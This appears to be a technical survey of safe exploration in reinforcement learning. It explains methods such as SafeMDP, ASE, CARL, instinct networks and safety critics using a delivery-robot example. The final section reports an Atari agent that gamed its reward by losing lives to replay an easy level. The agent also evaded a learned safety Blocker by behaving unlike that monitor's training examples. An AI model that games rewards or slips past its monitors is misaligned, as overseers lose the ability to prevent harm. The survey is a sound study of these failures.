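Many researchers also drop the Lipschitz bound. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) certifies a quadrotor's controller setting as safe whenever the lower end of that setting's confidence interval is above the threshold. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), several popular variants of SafeOpt compute their safe sets without a Lipschitz bound.

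Such a rule still contains an assumption about smoothness. Suppose a Gaussian process starts with a mean at the threshold, a standard deviation of 2 degrees and a length scale of 1 metre, which controls how quickly the influence of a measurement fades with distance. The robot makes one precise measurement, 3 degrees above the threshold. With intervals of two standard deviations, the lower end at distance $d$ is

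$$3u-4\sqrt{1-u^2},\qquad u=e^{-d^2/2}.$$

This reaches zero at $u = 0.8$, so the robot certifies points within 0.67 metres. If the designers set the length scale at 2 metres, the distance doubles to 1.34 metres. A length scale that is too long therefore has the same effect as a Lipschitz bound that is too low.

A bound on the RKHS norm also limits how far one measurement carries. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses the inequality

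$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le \lVert g\rVert_k\sqrt{2\big(k(x,x)-k(x,x')\big)},$$

where $g$ is the safety value, $\lVert g\rVert_k$ is its norm and the kernel $k$ expresses how similar two points are. Take a Gaussian kernel with a length scale of 1 metre and a maximum of 1. If the norm is at most 5, a value 3 above the threshold certifies points within 0.63 metres. If the designers put the limit at 2.5, it certifies points within 1.6 metres.

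### Places the robot can reach and leave

SafeOpt can test any certified choice next, but a robot has to drive to each new place and may get stuck there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds the conditions that the agent must be able to reach the new state from its current safe set and return through certified states. A level platform at the bottom of a steep ramp fails this test even though the platform itself is safe.

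The SafeMDP algorithm picks the most uncertain state that might enlarge the safe set, moves the agent there by the shortest path certified as safe, takes a measurement and updates its Gaussian process. The initial safe set can be a single state, provided that some action leaves the agent where it is. SafeMDP is given the result of every move in advance and has to learn only which states are safe. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, the agent must be able to return home, but SafeMDP needs less computation because it treats safety separately from where moves lead.

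*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applies the smoothness assumption to a machine whose dynamics are partly unknown. The machine is a simulated pendulum that must balance upright, with a motor too weak to recover it once it leans past a certain angle. The first policy was based on a model with too small a mass and no friction, and it kept the pendulum up only when the pendulum was already close to upright.

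To find where a policy is safe, Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the upright position and positive elsewhere. It works like height in a bowl. If the policy lowers $v$ from every state where $v$ is at most $c$, a pendulum that starts in this region stays there and eventually comes upright. A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and uses a Lipschitz bound for the states in between. Suppose every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, and the change in $v$ varies by at most 5 per unit of distance. Then $v$ must fall by more than 0.05 at each grid point, even under the worst plausible prediction.

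The agent next takes the measurement it is most uncertain about, among those that would keep the pendulum inside the region. It uses the new data to improve the model, then uses the model to improve the policy and enlarge the region. After 50 measurements, during which the pendulum never fell, the region was much larger and the policy, now a small neural network, balanced the pendulum far better than at the start. This showed that an agent could learn safely from a poor initial policy, but only on a simulated machine with few state variables. A grid fine enough for a humanoid robot would have far too many points to check.

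SafeOpt and SafeMDP can take many measurements in places irrelevant to the task. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presented an add-on called GoOSE that avoids this. A separate algorithm, which does not have to account for safety, proposes where to go. GoOSE maintains one set of states it has certified as safe and a larger set of states that might still prove safe. If the proposed state is in the first set, the agent goes there. Otherwise GoOSE takes measurements relevant to that state's safety until it can certify the state or rule it out.

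In 64 simulated rover trips at 16 real sites on Mars, GoOSE needed 30 per cent as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to its goal, and its exploration cost was 12.7 per cent of SafeMDP's. Another method, SEO, had an exploration cost of only 0.7 per cent of SafeMDP's, but it needed somewhat more measurements than GoOSE and about 14 times as much computing time, and it is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

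GoOSE relied on considerable prior knowledge in these tests. The researchers tuned its Gaussian process to each site with 1,000 noisy measurements, which they suggest could come from satellite images. They also used confidence intervals instead of a Lipschitz bound, because the bound is hard to estimate.

### What later methods kept

Most later methods, including SOOPER and the method of Vignola and colleagues, still start from something safe and assume that nearby points behave alike. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) uses a Lipschitz bound to enlarge the set of states it can certify as safe.

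Some recent work replaces the standard Gaussian process, which needs about a thousand times as much computation for ten times as many measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* keeps SafeMDP's safe start, Lipschitz rule and return paths, but estimates each safety value from a weighted average of measurements within a distance $\lambda$. Each new measurement then takes the same small amount of computation. However, safety values within that distance can differ by up to $L\lambda$, so the average can be wrong by that much, and more data does not remove this error. With $L = 2$ degrees per metre and $\lambda = 0.5$ metres, the robot must always allow for an error of 1 degree.

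In a test on Martian terrain where one-sixth of the map was too steep, the new method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for a method based on Gaussian processes. The new method entered no unsafe states, while the other entered one. The paper also reports that the new method certified nearly three times as many safe states, but this ratio is doubtful because it is based on a count of 1,979, and the map has only 1,600 squares. The new method expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations, which matters for a real robot because it has to drive to each place it measures.

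### Analogies between actions

Two places can behave alike even when they are far apart. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) gives the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two tall buildings in 1974. A walker can practise on a similar rope a few feet above the ground. The practice rope may be miles away, but the same step changes the walker's position in the same way on both ropes.

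Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), needs the following information before it starts:

- a set of safe states and actions within which the agent can move about freely;
- a list of immediately dangerous states and actions;
- a rule that matches the outcomes of one action with those of another, and a limit $\Delta$ on how much their probabilities differ;
- a number $\tau$ such that every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least $\tau$.

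Let $T(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and let $\alpha(s')$ be the matching outcome for action $\tilde a$ in state $\tilde s$. The designers promise that

$$\sum_{s'}\big|T(s,a,s')-T(\tilde s,\tilde a,\alpha(s'))\big|\le\Delta .$$

For the delivery robot, the matching outcomes might be "one square forward" and "one square to the left". If the robot tries to move forward on a practice square, and goes forward 90 per cent of the time and slides left 10 per cent of the time, but the figures on another square are 88 and 12 per cent, the two moves differ by 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04.

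This guarantee lets the agent reuse evidence from one square in another. If the estimated probabilities for the practice square are within $w$ of the truth, the same estimates are within $w + \Delta$ of the truth for the other square. The agent takes the estimate from whichever state and action gives the narrowest interval after adding $\Delta$, rather than pooling data from all similar squares.

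After $n$ tries of an action, with $|S|$ states and a permitted chance $\delta_T$ that the interval is wrong, the width is

$$w=\sqrt{\frac{2\big[\ln(2^{|S|}-2)-\ln\delta_T\big]}{n}} .$$

ASE considers a new action only when the action's total uncertainty is below $\tau/2$. Suppose the floor has 400 squares, $\tau$ is 0.1 and $\delta_T$ is 0.001. The robot then needs about 227,000 tries on the practice square if the analogy is perfect, and about 631,000 if $\Delta$ is 0.02. Roderick and colleagues do not present their theory as a tight estimate of the data needed, but with numbers this large, the robot has to practice somewhere harmless.

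The number $\tau$ lets the agent conclude that an outcome is impossible. Every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\tau$, which is 0.1 here. If the robot has never seen a slide and the uncertainty is below 0.1, the true probability of a slide must also be below 0.1, so a slide cannot happen. Without such a number, even a million safe moves could not rule out a tiny chance of a fall.

### How ASE extends its safe set

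ASE first collects all actions outside its safe set that are not immediately dangerous and whose outcomes it can predict well enough. It then removes those that the agent cannot reach from the safe set or cannot return from. It also removes any action that could lead to a state with no safe action left. Removing one action can make another unsafe, so the algorithm repeats these checks until nothing changes, then adds the remaining actions to the safe set.

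Suppose the robot is about to cross a narrow ramp it has never used. Practice elsewhere has shown that a forward move can slide one square to the left. On the first ramp square, a slide would leave the robot on a ledge with no way off, so ASE rejects the move, however rare the slide is. If the ledge did connect to a path back, and the robot could also predict the results of the moves on that path well enough, ASE could add the whole group of moves at once.

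The agent computes the best route to its goal under optimistic assumptions about the dynamics, and follows the route if every state and action on it is in the safe set. Otherwise, it practises only those actions in the safe set that resemble the uncertain ones along the route. This approach is similar to GoOSE's, but applies to an environment where actions have random outcomes.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designers choose, the agent never takes a dangerous action during an arbitrarily long run. This is a much stronger guarantee than a high chance of safety at each step. They also prove that the agent behaves nearly as well as the best safe policy on all but a limited number of steps. This second result requires that, for any safe place the agent might want to add to its safe set, the set always contains close matches for the actions on a path back. Without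 such matches, the agent stays safe but may never leave its starting area.

### Experiments with islands and platforms

The experiments with ASE used two small simulated worlds. The first is a grid with five islands surrounded by dangerous squares, and the agent has to jump between islands to reach its goal. Two actions count as analogous if they are the same action in nearby squares. The second is a platform game in which a bad jump can make a dangerous state unavoidable several steps before the agent reaches it. There, two actions are analogous if they are the same action on the same type of surface (sand, ice or concrete) and the agent's situation differs only in its horizontal position.

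They also gave the analogies to three standard learning algorithms that ignore safety. The table shows the average number of unsafe states each method reached.

| Method | Island grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE, which explores towards the goal | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max, which explores everything | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |

The three standard algorithms had the same information about similarity as ASE, but it was not enough to keep them safe. An agent also needs a safe place to start and a rule against leaving the set it has certified as safe. When Roderick and colleagues added these to R-Max and ε-greedy, both algorithms avoided every unsafe state, but they took many more poor actions than ASE before they learned the task. The researchers built these safe versions themselves because no earlier method had the same aims. The results come from five runs in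 worlds with a limited number of states and do not show whether analogies would work for a robot that navigates by camera.

### The edge of a stairwell

In an office building, the floor may be level up to the first stair, where the slope jumps from 0 to about 30 degrees. A robot on level floor has a safety value of 5. With a Lipschitz bound of 2 degrees per metre, it certifies everything within 2.5 metres as safe, including a staircase 1 metre away. Turchetta and colleagues, in their SafeMDP paper, say that when the safety measure is discontinuous, an agent without prior knowledge cannot ensure that every state it visits is safe.

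A higher bound does not solve the problem, because the robot could then never move to the next square on its map. If the squares are half a metre apart, the slope can change by 30 degrees from one to the next, so the correct bound is at least 60 degrees per metre. With that bound, the robot could certify only points within 5 / 60 metres, or about 8 centimetres. The designers could choose a different safety value that changes gradually, such as the distance to the nearest drop, but the robot would then need a sensor that detects a drop before the robot reaches it.

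ASE assumes that neighbouring squares behave alike only if the designers say so. The robot can learn on an open tiled floor that it sometimes slides one square sideways when it moves forward. By analogy, it could slide the same way on the tiles beside the stairwell and fall. ASE therefore never certifies a forward move there as safe, even if the robot has never been near a staircase.

However, ASE can do this only because its list of dangers includes the stairwell. It starts with that list and has to learn where its moves lead, whereas SafeMDP starts with an exact model of its moves and has to find the dangers. A Lipschitz bound therefore helps a robot that moves reliably in an unfamiliar place, while analogies help a robot whose motion is uncertain in a place where people have already marked the dangers.

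### Allowing for sudden changes

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) have the designer supply a program that generates random functions resembling the unknown one, instead of a Lipschitz bound or an RKHS norm. The agent generates many functions that fit its measurements, allowing for noise, and records their lowest and highest values at each point. It certifies a point as safe if the lowest value is above the threshold. If some of the generated functions contain jumps, the bounds allow for jumps too.

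In an example with 1,000 possible settings, the standard theory required 21,338 generated functions. A second method, which counts how many functions determine the bounds, needed 674 functions for the final bounds and 1,877 in total.

Tokmak and colleagues used this second method to tune two settings of a controller for a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to balance upright. The controller improved over 20 rounds of tuning without breaking its limits on the angles of the arm and the rod. The chosen safety level of 90 per cent for each test would have allowed about two unsafe tests in 20. The functions in this experiment were smooth. The team demonstrated the method on functions with jumps only in a synthetic example, where the bounds contained the true function.

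For the delivery robot, this method could represent a stairwell but could not determine where it is. If the program places a stairwell on the next square in 5 per cent of its functions, about 34 of 674 functions would have one there, and the robot could not certify the square without further information. If the program never generates stairwells, the robot may certify a square that contains one and fall.

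### When the similarity is false

Suppose the designers set $\Delta = 0$ for all tiled floors, so ASE treats them as behaving identically. The robot practises in a hall where it never slides. The tiles beside the stairwell are polished, and 30 per cent of forward moves there slide over the edge. The true difference between a forward move in the hall and one beside the stairwell is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. After enough practice in the hall, ASE rules out slides and certifies the move beside the stairwell as safe. The robot then has a 30 per cent chance of falling on its first attempt.

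More practice in the hall makes the agent more confident without making it safer. Even if the robot survived its slides, it would be slow to correct the error, because ASE uses whichever estimate has the narrower interval. After 227,000 tries in the hall and a hundred on the polished tiles, ASE would still use the estimate from the hall.

The designers could allow for differences by choosing a larger $\Delta$, but ASE cannot use an analogy if $\Delta$ is $\tau/2$ or more. With $\tau = 0.1$, this rules out any pair of floors where the chance of a slide may differ by 2.5 percentage points or more. The designers could also treat polished and unpolished tiles as separate surfaces, but the robot would then need somewhere safe to practise on polished tiles before it could learn to pass the stairwell.

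A false analogy affects only the actions it connects, whereas a Lipschitz bound that is too low can mislead the robot anywhere on the floor. Analogies may also remain useful when the robot moves to a new building, since the assumption that tiled areas behave alike does not depend on the floor plan. But somebody still has to mark the new stairwells and check that the tiles are the same kind.

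## Experience from earlier tasks, simulators and recordings

The delivery robot may have worked in other buildings, or practised in a simulator, where a fall does no damage. Its owners may also have recordings of past accidents. If the new building has the same dangers as the old ones, lessons from those accidents can help protect the robot from its first delivery onward, and nobody has to write the dangers down.

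### Actions that were bad in every earlier task

Some moves are bad for one delivery route and good for another, while a move into the stairwell is bad for all of them. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* uses this difference to separate dangerous moves from merely unhelpful ones. It starts from tasks that the agent has already learned. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect in task $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible, and let $V_i(s)$ be the highest of these values over all actions. The undesirability of an action is its shortfall from the best value, as a fraction of that value:

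$$w_i(s,a)=\left|1-\frac{Q_i(s,a)}{V_i(s)}\right| .$$

The method averages this score over the tasks and multiplies the average by a measure of how similar the scores are, which is 1 when they are all equal. It classifies the action as dangerous if the product exceeds a threshold, which was 0.35 in one experiment.

Suppose the robot has learned to deliver to a north office and a south office, and its best move is worth 40 points in both tasks. A move into the stairwell is worth 0 in both, so it scores 1 in each task and the product is 1. A move north is worth 40 in the first task and 20 in the second, so it scores 0 and 0.5, which gives a lower product. The method therefore selects only the move into the stairwell.

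The agent then infers the rewards for the selected actions in the old tasks, and learns a prior policy from those rewards alone. In a new task, it checks each exploratory action against this prior with probability $\rho$, usually 0.95. If the action scores below the average for that state under the prior, the agent picks another at random.

Karimpanal and colleagues calculate how much this helps. Suppose $U$ of the $|A|$ available actions are unsafe and the prior recognises a fraction $C$ of them. Compared with ε-greedy exploration, the chance of an unsafe exploratory action changes by a factor of

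$$1-\frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C-U)}{|A|-U} .$$

With four moves, one of them unsafe, and $\rho = 0.95$, a perfect prior reduces the chance of an unsafe move at each step to 5 per cent of its former value, and a prior with $C = 0.9$ to 18 per cent. The robot that explored beside the stairwell with ε-greedy had a 92 per cent chance of falling within 100 steps, and would still have a 12 per cent chance with a perfect prior.

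In a 21-by-24 grid, an agent with a prior learned from four routes hit fewer obstacles while learning a fifth than agents without the prior. The prior also reduced collisions in Safety Gym, but an algorithm with direct access to the cost function was much safer. When the researchers added or removed obstacles in the grid, the old prior was a useful starting point for learning a new one, but it gave no benefit when they moved most obstacles two squares up and to the right.

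The rule against below-average actions causes trouble in open space, because some moves rank below average even in the middle of an empty room. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) tested the original method in three grid worlds where the agent had to get past lava to reach a goal. The agent stayed near its starting square and earned no reward.

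Doan, Le and Ta added a check on the state. A neural network compresses each image of the grid into 50 numbers and is trained to place images of dangerous positions close together and far from images of safe ones. The agent consults the prior only when its current image lies close to a stored dangerous one. With this check, the agent reached the goal and had far fewer accidents than agents without a safety method, but more than the agent that hardly moved. Two of the three test worlds were among the four that supplied the prior, so the experiment is weak evidence about unfamiliar places.

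### Practice in varied environments

These priors assume that a move has the same result in every task, but a new robot may be heavier or wider than the old one. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to driving a rental car for the first time. An experienced driver knows how cars can differ, so she drives slowly and takes wide turns until she has learned how this one responds.

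Their method, CARL, begins with practice in simulators that differ in some property hidden from the agent, such as the width of a car. The agent trains several neural networks to predict the next state and whether it will be catastrophic. In the new environment, it gives each possible sequence of actions $A$ the score

$$R_\lambda(A)=R(A)-\lambda\,g(A),$$

where $R(A)$ is the predicted reward. To get $g(A)$, the agent finds the share of networks that predict a catastrophe at each step and adds up these shares. The designers choose the weight $\lambda$.

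Suppose the delivery robot could cut a corner for a predicted reward of 30, but two of its five networks predict that it will hit the wall at one step. With $\lambda = 50$, the score is $30 - 50 \times 0.4 = 10$. A wide turn with a predicted reward of 22 and no predicted collision scores 22, so the robot takes it. As the robot collects data in the new building, it retrains the networks and their predictions become more precise.

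In the driving task, the practice cars were between 0.05 and 0.1 units wide, and the car in the hardest test was 0.2 units wide. CARL was the only method that completed the turn at that width. Every other method hit the edge of the road in nearly all ten episodes. CARL drove more slowly, took a wider turn, and sometimes reversed to finish it.

In a second test, a simulated running robot had a disabled front foot. CARL earned a reward of about 1,400 with the fewest catastrophes, compared with about 1,200 for a version that used the same kind of model without caution. A variant of CARL that needs no record of catastrophes, and only avoids low predicted rewards, earned about 750.

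CARL did much worse at balancing a pole. It was trained on poles of length 0.4 to 0.8. At lengths of 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed in almost every episode, although CARL took longer to fail.

Later work looked for safety guarantees. *SPiDR* (2025) notes that an agent trained across varied simulators may still be unsafe on the real machine if it only has to keep its average cost below the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and a robot practises on ten simulated floors, with a cost of 2 on nine of them and 60 on a slippery one. The average is 7.8, which is within the limit, but if the real floor resembles the slippery one, the cost is six times the limit. *SPiDR* instead requires an upper bound on the real cost to stay below the limit.

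*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) lets the agent train freely on a range of tasks and then refine what it has learned on the real one. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the agent stays safe during this last stage, and that the amount of data it needs matches the theoretical minimum. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) estimates the probability that an agent will avoid unsafe regions forever, given its physical state and its belief about which task it faces. A robot that is unsure whether the floor is wet would count as less safe near the stairs than one in the same place that knows the floor is dry.

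### Instincts

Rats avoid a compound in the urine of carnivores without having to learn that it signals danger. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, gave an artificial agent something similar. One neural network, the policy, learns each new task. A second, the instinct, stays fixed during the agent's life and can override the first. The agent's movement in each direction is

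$$a = m\,a_{\text{policy}} + (1-m)\,a_{\text{instinct}},$$

where the instinct network chooses $m$ between 0 and 1. If the policy proposes to move 10 centimetres towards an edge, and the instinct network sets $m$ to 0.2 and proposes 10 centimetres in the other direction, the robot moves 6 centimetres away from the edge.

Grbic and Risi produced both networks with an evolutionary algorithm. In each generation, 480 agents learned to reach four goals on a flat map with four no-go zones, and lost 10 points for every step inside a zone. The best tenth became the parents of the next generation. The agents therefore had most of their accidents during evolution. The table shows how the finished agents and several altered versions performed while learning to reach the goals.

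| Agent | Average violations | Distance score (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Evolved agent with its instinct removed | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Evolved instinct with a random policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |
| Ordinary learning from a random start | 75.9 | −13.3 |

Evolution without an instinct also produced a safe agent, but that agent often failed to reach its goals. The evolved instinct cut a random policy's violations by more than half, but violations came close to zero only when the instinct was paired with the policy that had evolved alongside it. Grbic and Risi assumed that the hazards are the same in every task.

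A year later, in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) replaced evolution with a procedure that needs less computation. A policy first learns to reach a goal on an empty map. The researchers then freeze this policy, add 24 hazard zones and train an instinct network to keep the agent out of them. The network's reward is highest when it leaves the policy in control, and it receives a large penalty when the agent enters a zone. Afterwards, an untrained policy learns a different task with the instinct protecting it. In Safety Gym, this agent had significantly fewer violations than a standard one and performed about as well. This method too depends on hazards looking the same to the agent's sensors in every task.

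### Caution from uncertainty about the reward

In the experiments with instincts and with the better version of CARL, someone had to mark the dangerous states during practice. Mohammedalamen and colleagues wanted an agent to become cautious without such labels. Their agent trains many neural networks to predict rewards, using the same familiar data but different starting values. The networks' predictions agree in familiar situations but may differ in new ones.

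The first test uses pictures of handwritten digits. Ten actions each name a digit, and the agent earns 1 point for the right one and nothing for a wrong one. An eleventh action, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. The agent isn't told that this action is safe and has to learn it from experience. After training on digits, the agent receives pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct.

Suppose the networks predict an average of 0.6 points for answering "5" to a picture of a boot, although some predict 0. All of them predict 0.25 for asking for help. An agent that maximises the average prediction answers "5", while one that maximises the lowest prediction asks for help. The algorithm, called k-of-N, draws $N$ of the reward predictions and improves the policy on the $k$ predictions under which it does worst. With $k = N$ the agent is risk-neutral, and a small $k$ makes it cautious.

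With $k = 1$, $N = 20$ and a separate policy for each picture, the agent asked for help on 89 per cent of the clothing pictures and 68 per cent of the pictures of letters. The letters it did not ask about, such as "o" and "s", often resembled digits. It still named almost all digits correctly. When one policy had to cover all the clothing pictures, the agent asked for help on only 29 per cent of them, because the algorithm then planned for the worst average over all the pictures instead of the worst case for each one.

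Another test has no help action. A correct "9" earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 1.22, while a correct "0" earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.22. A blind guess loses 0.1 points on average either way, but the gains and losses are smaller for low numbers. The cautious agents chose lower numbers for clothing than the others, although nobody had told them that low numbers were safer.

In a small driving world, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but afterwards they also appeared on the road. Agents that used the average prediction almost always drove at full speed. Cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speed.

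The method still needs prior knowledge of exactly how the agent's actions change the state, and the states must be few enough to list. It also needs enough data. With 600 training pictures instead of 60,000, the cautious settings no longer made the agent ask for help more often, because the networks had not yet learned that asking always gives a reward of 0.25. In the driving world, the reward function already penalised collisions in the ditch, and some networks extended that penalty to the road. If the agent had never been penalised for hitting anything, it would have had little reason to slow down.

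In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) applied the idea to a simulated robot that waters plants and gets no feedback when its owners are away. A network that predicts the missing rewards lets the robot keep working, but the network can wrongly extend what it has learned to situations where nobody gives feedback. They found that a version of the k-of-N method made the robot act cautiously in those situations.

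### Critics trained on recorded failures

A safety critic is a learned estimate of how likely an action is to lead to failure later. Let $c$ be 1 if the agent fails at the current step and 0 otherwise. A common form of critic satisfies

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action that leads to certain failure two steps later has a value of 0.81. A designer's shield makes a similar calculation from a written model, whereas the critic learns its values from records of what happened. The agent rejects an action if its value is above a threshold.

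In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) use a neural network as a critic to protect a robot arm that has learned a task from demonstrations and now improves by practice. The critic predicts the next few steps and any failures in them. If the predicted risk is too high, the arm switches to a recovery policy it has learned from demonstrations of escapes from near-failures. The critic and the recovery policy stay fixed while the arm practises.

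People spent 30 to 60 minutes per task recording demonstrations on a real robot arm by remote control. In some demonstrations, they deliberately steered the arm into the failures they expected, such as pushing a supposedly fragile object into a wall. Over 50 practice episodes per task, the arm had 73.1 per cent fewer failures on average and performed 11.3 per cent better than it did with the same learning method and no protection.

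In four simulated tasks, failures fell by an average of 43.6 per cent, but the protected arm still failed in 879 to 3,393 episodes per task over a million steps. A simpler critic, which estimates the long-term risk directly instead of predicting the next few steps, led to 92 per cent more failures in a task with a rolling ball. The researchers chose the recorded failures to match those the arm was likely to meet during practice. They suggest that training on failures from many tasks and machines might help with kinds of failure missing from the recordings.

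Critics can also detect danger that builds up gradually. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained several critics to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fall within the next few steps, and gave more weight to the pessimistic ones. The robot had fewer catastrophic failures when the terrain changed or something pushed it.

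Some methods learn entirely from recordings, such as FOCAL, from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026). According to the paper, FOCAL's safety depends on how accurate its critics are, and it cannot guarantee safety in each state. For future work, the paper proposes penalising actions that the recordings cover poorly.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

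Recordings of people who never have accidents also contain information about danger. Suppose a porter who knows the building and wants to save steps always takes a 20-step route to an office, although a 12-step route exists. Something must be wrong with the shorter route. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the general approach as a search for the constraint that best separates the places an expert visits from those a learned policy visits while seeking the same reward.

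*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that needs only safe demonstrations. The method uses them to learn how the machine moves. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions, simulates the results and keeps the variations that would have earned more reward than the expert. A neural network learns to mark these variations as forbidden and the demonstrated behaviour as allowed.

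This step is justified if the expert's behaviour is the best that the constraints permit, because any variation that earns more must then break a constraint. This argument does not identify where the violation occurs, so the method spreads the blame over the whole variation.

In four simulated mazes, the method's inferred forbidden area overlapped with the true one by 71 per cent on average (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). The best earlier method reached 43 per cent, even though it also had recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. On routes planned with the new method's maps, 4 to 9 per cent of steps were in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for the earlier method. For a simulated four-legged robot, unsafe steps fell from 87.5 to 2.8 in every 1,000.

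The argument fails if the demonstrator has other aims. If the porter takes the long way because it passes the coffee machine, the robot may conclude that the short corridor is dangerous. Zhang, Chou and Chiu assume in their main method that the reward is known. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming this and for assuming that all the demonstrators want the same thing. Its method groups the demonstrations by preference and looks for constraints that every group respects, so a detour that only coffee drinkers take would count as a preference.

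### A hazard that no old building had

All these methods transfer knowledge only of dangers that appeared in the earlier experience, or of similar ones. The method in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* requires considerable overlap between the undesirable actions in the old and new environments. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) raises the broader concern that transfer methods relying on a structure common to all tasks may fail when the new task is very different.

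Suppose the delivery robot has worked in ten office buildings with stairwells, furniture and people. The eleventh has a pool in the lobby, filled to floor level. The robot's distance sensors measure a flat, open surface, so it could drive into the water and break.

In the old buildings, moves onto flat, open floor were never consistently bad, so the prior does not mark the move into the pool as dangerous, and $C$ is 0 there. It still rejects one of the three harmless moves, because some move always ranks below average. With $\rho = 0.95$, the formula gives a factor of 1.32, so the robot is about a third more likely to enter the pool on an exploratory move than it would be without the prior.

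CARL's networks were trained on different floors and weights but never on water, so they can all predict that crossing a pool is safe, in which case the penalty is zero. An instinct trained on stairwells has not learned to intervene at a pool, and a critic trained on recorded falls assigns the pool a low risk.

The k-of-N method is more likely to work if the robot also has a camera. The water may look unlike any floor in the training data, so the reward predictions may disagree and the robot may keep away. But if the pool looks like polished stone, the predictions can agree, just as the agent in the digit test could mistake the letter "o" for a zero.

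Even a very long record from the old buildings would provide little evidence of how common such pools are. If one building in ten has a pool, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten buildings chosen at random include none. A million more steps in the same ten buildings would not change this, because each building either has a pool or does not.

Recordings from the new building would be more useful. If the porters there walk 20 steps around the pool when the direct route takes 12, the robot can infer before its first delivery that something on the direct route is forbidden. It could not infer this about a pool in a corner of the lobby, because the porters would have no reason to cross that corner anyway. An exploring robot might still drive there.

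## Asking people during learning

The porters in the eleventh building know about the pool, even if nobody told the robot's designers. A porter could stop the robot at the edge of the water, watch a simulated trip through the lobby and mark the step into the pool as dangerous, or answer when the robot asks about a type of floor it hasn't crossed before. Researchers have developed methods for all three, which give the agent the knowledge when it needs it, so nobody has to list the dangers in advance.

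### A person who blocks actions

In the *Trial without Error* experiments, a person watched an agent learn to play Atari games. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers used the person's decisions to train a neural network, the Blocker, which then took over for the rest of the agent's training.

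Since nothing in an Atari game does real harm, Saunders and colleagues treated certain outcomes as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the Blocker supervised them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

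Agents that were penalized for catastrophic actions, but not blocked from taking them, did not become safe. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten as it continued to learn.

An early version of the Blocker failed in Road Runner because the agent could score more points by losing a life at the right moment and repeating the first level, where points were easier to earn. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The death rate then rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained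 the Blocker, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

They also estimated how much human time the method needs:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}} .$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours of human time. The Blocker takes more human time to train when the agent is safer, because catastrophic observations are rarer. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

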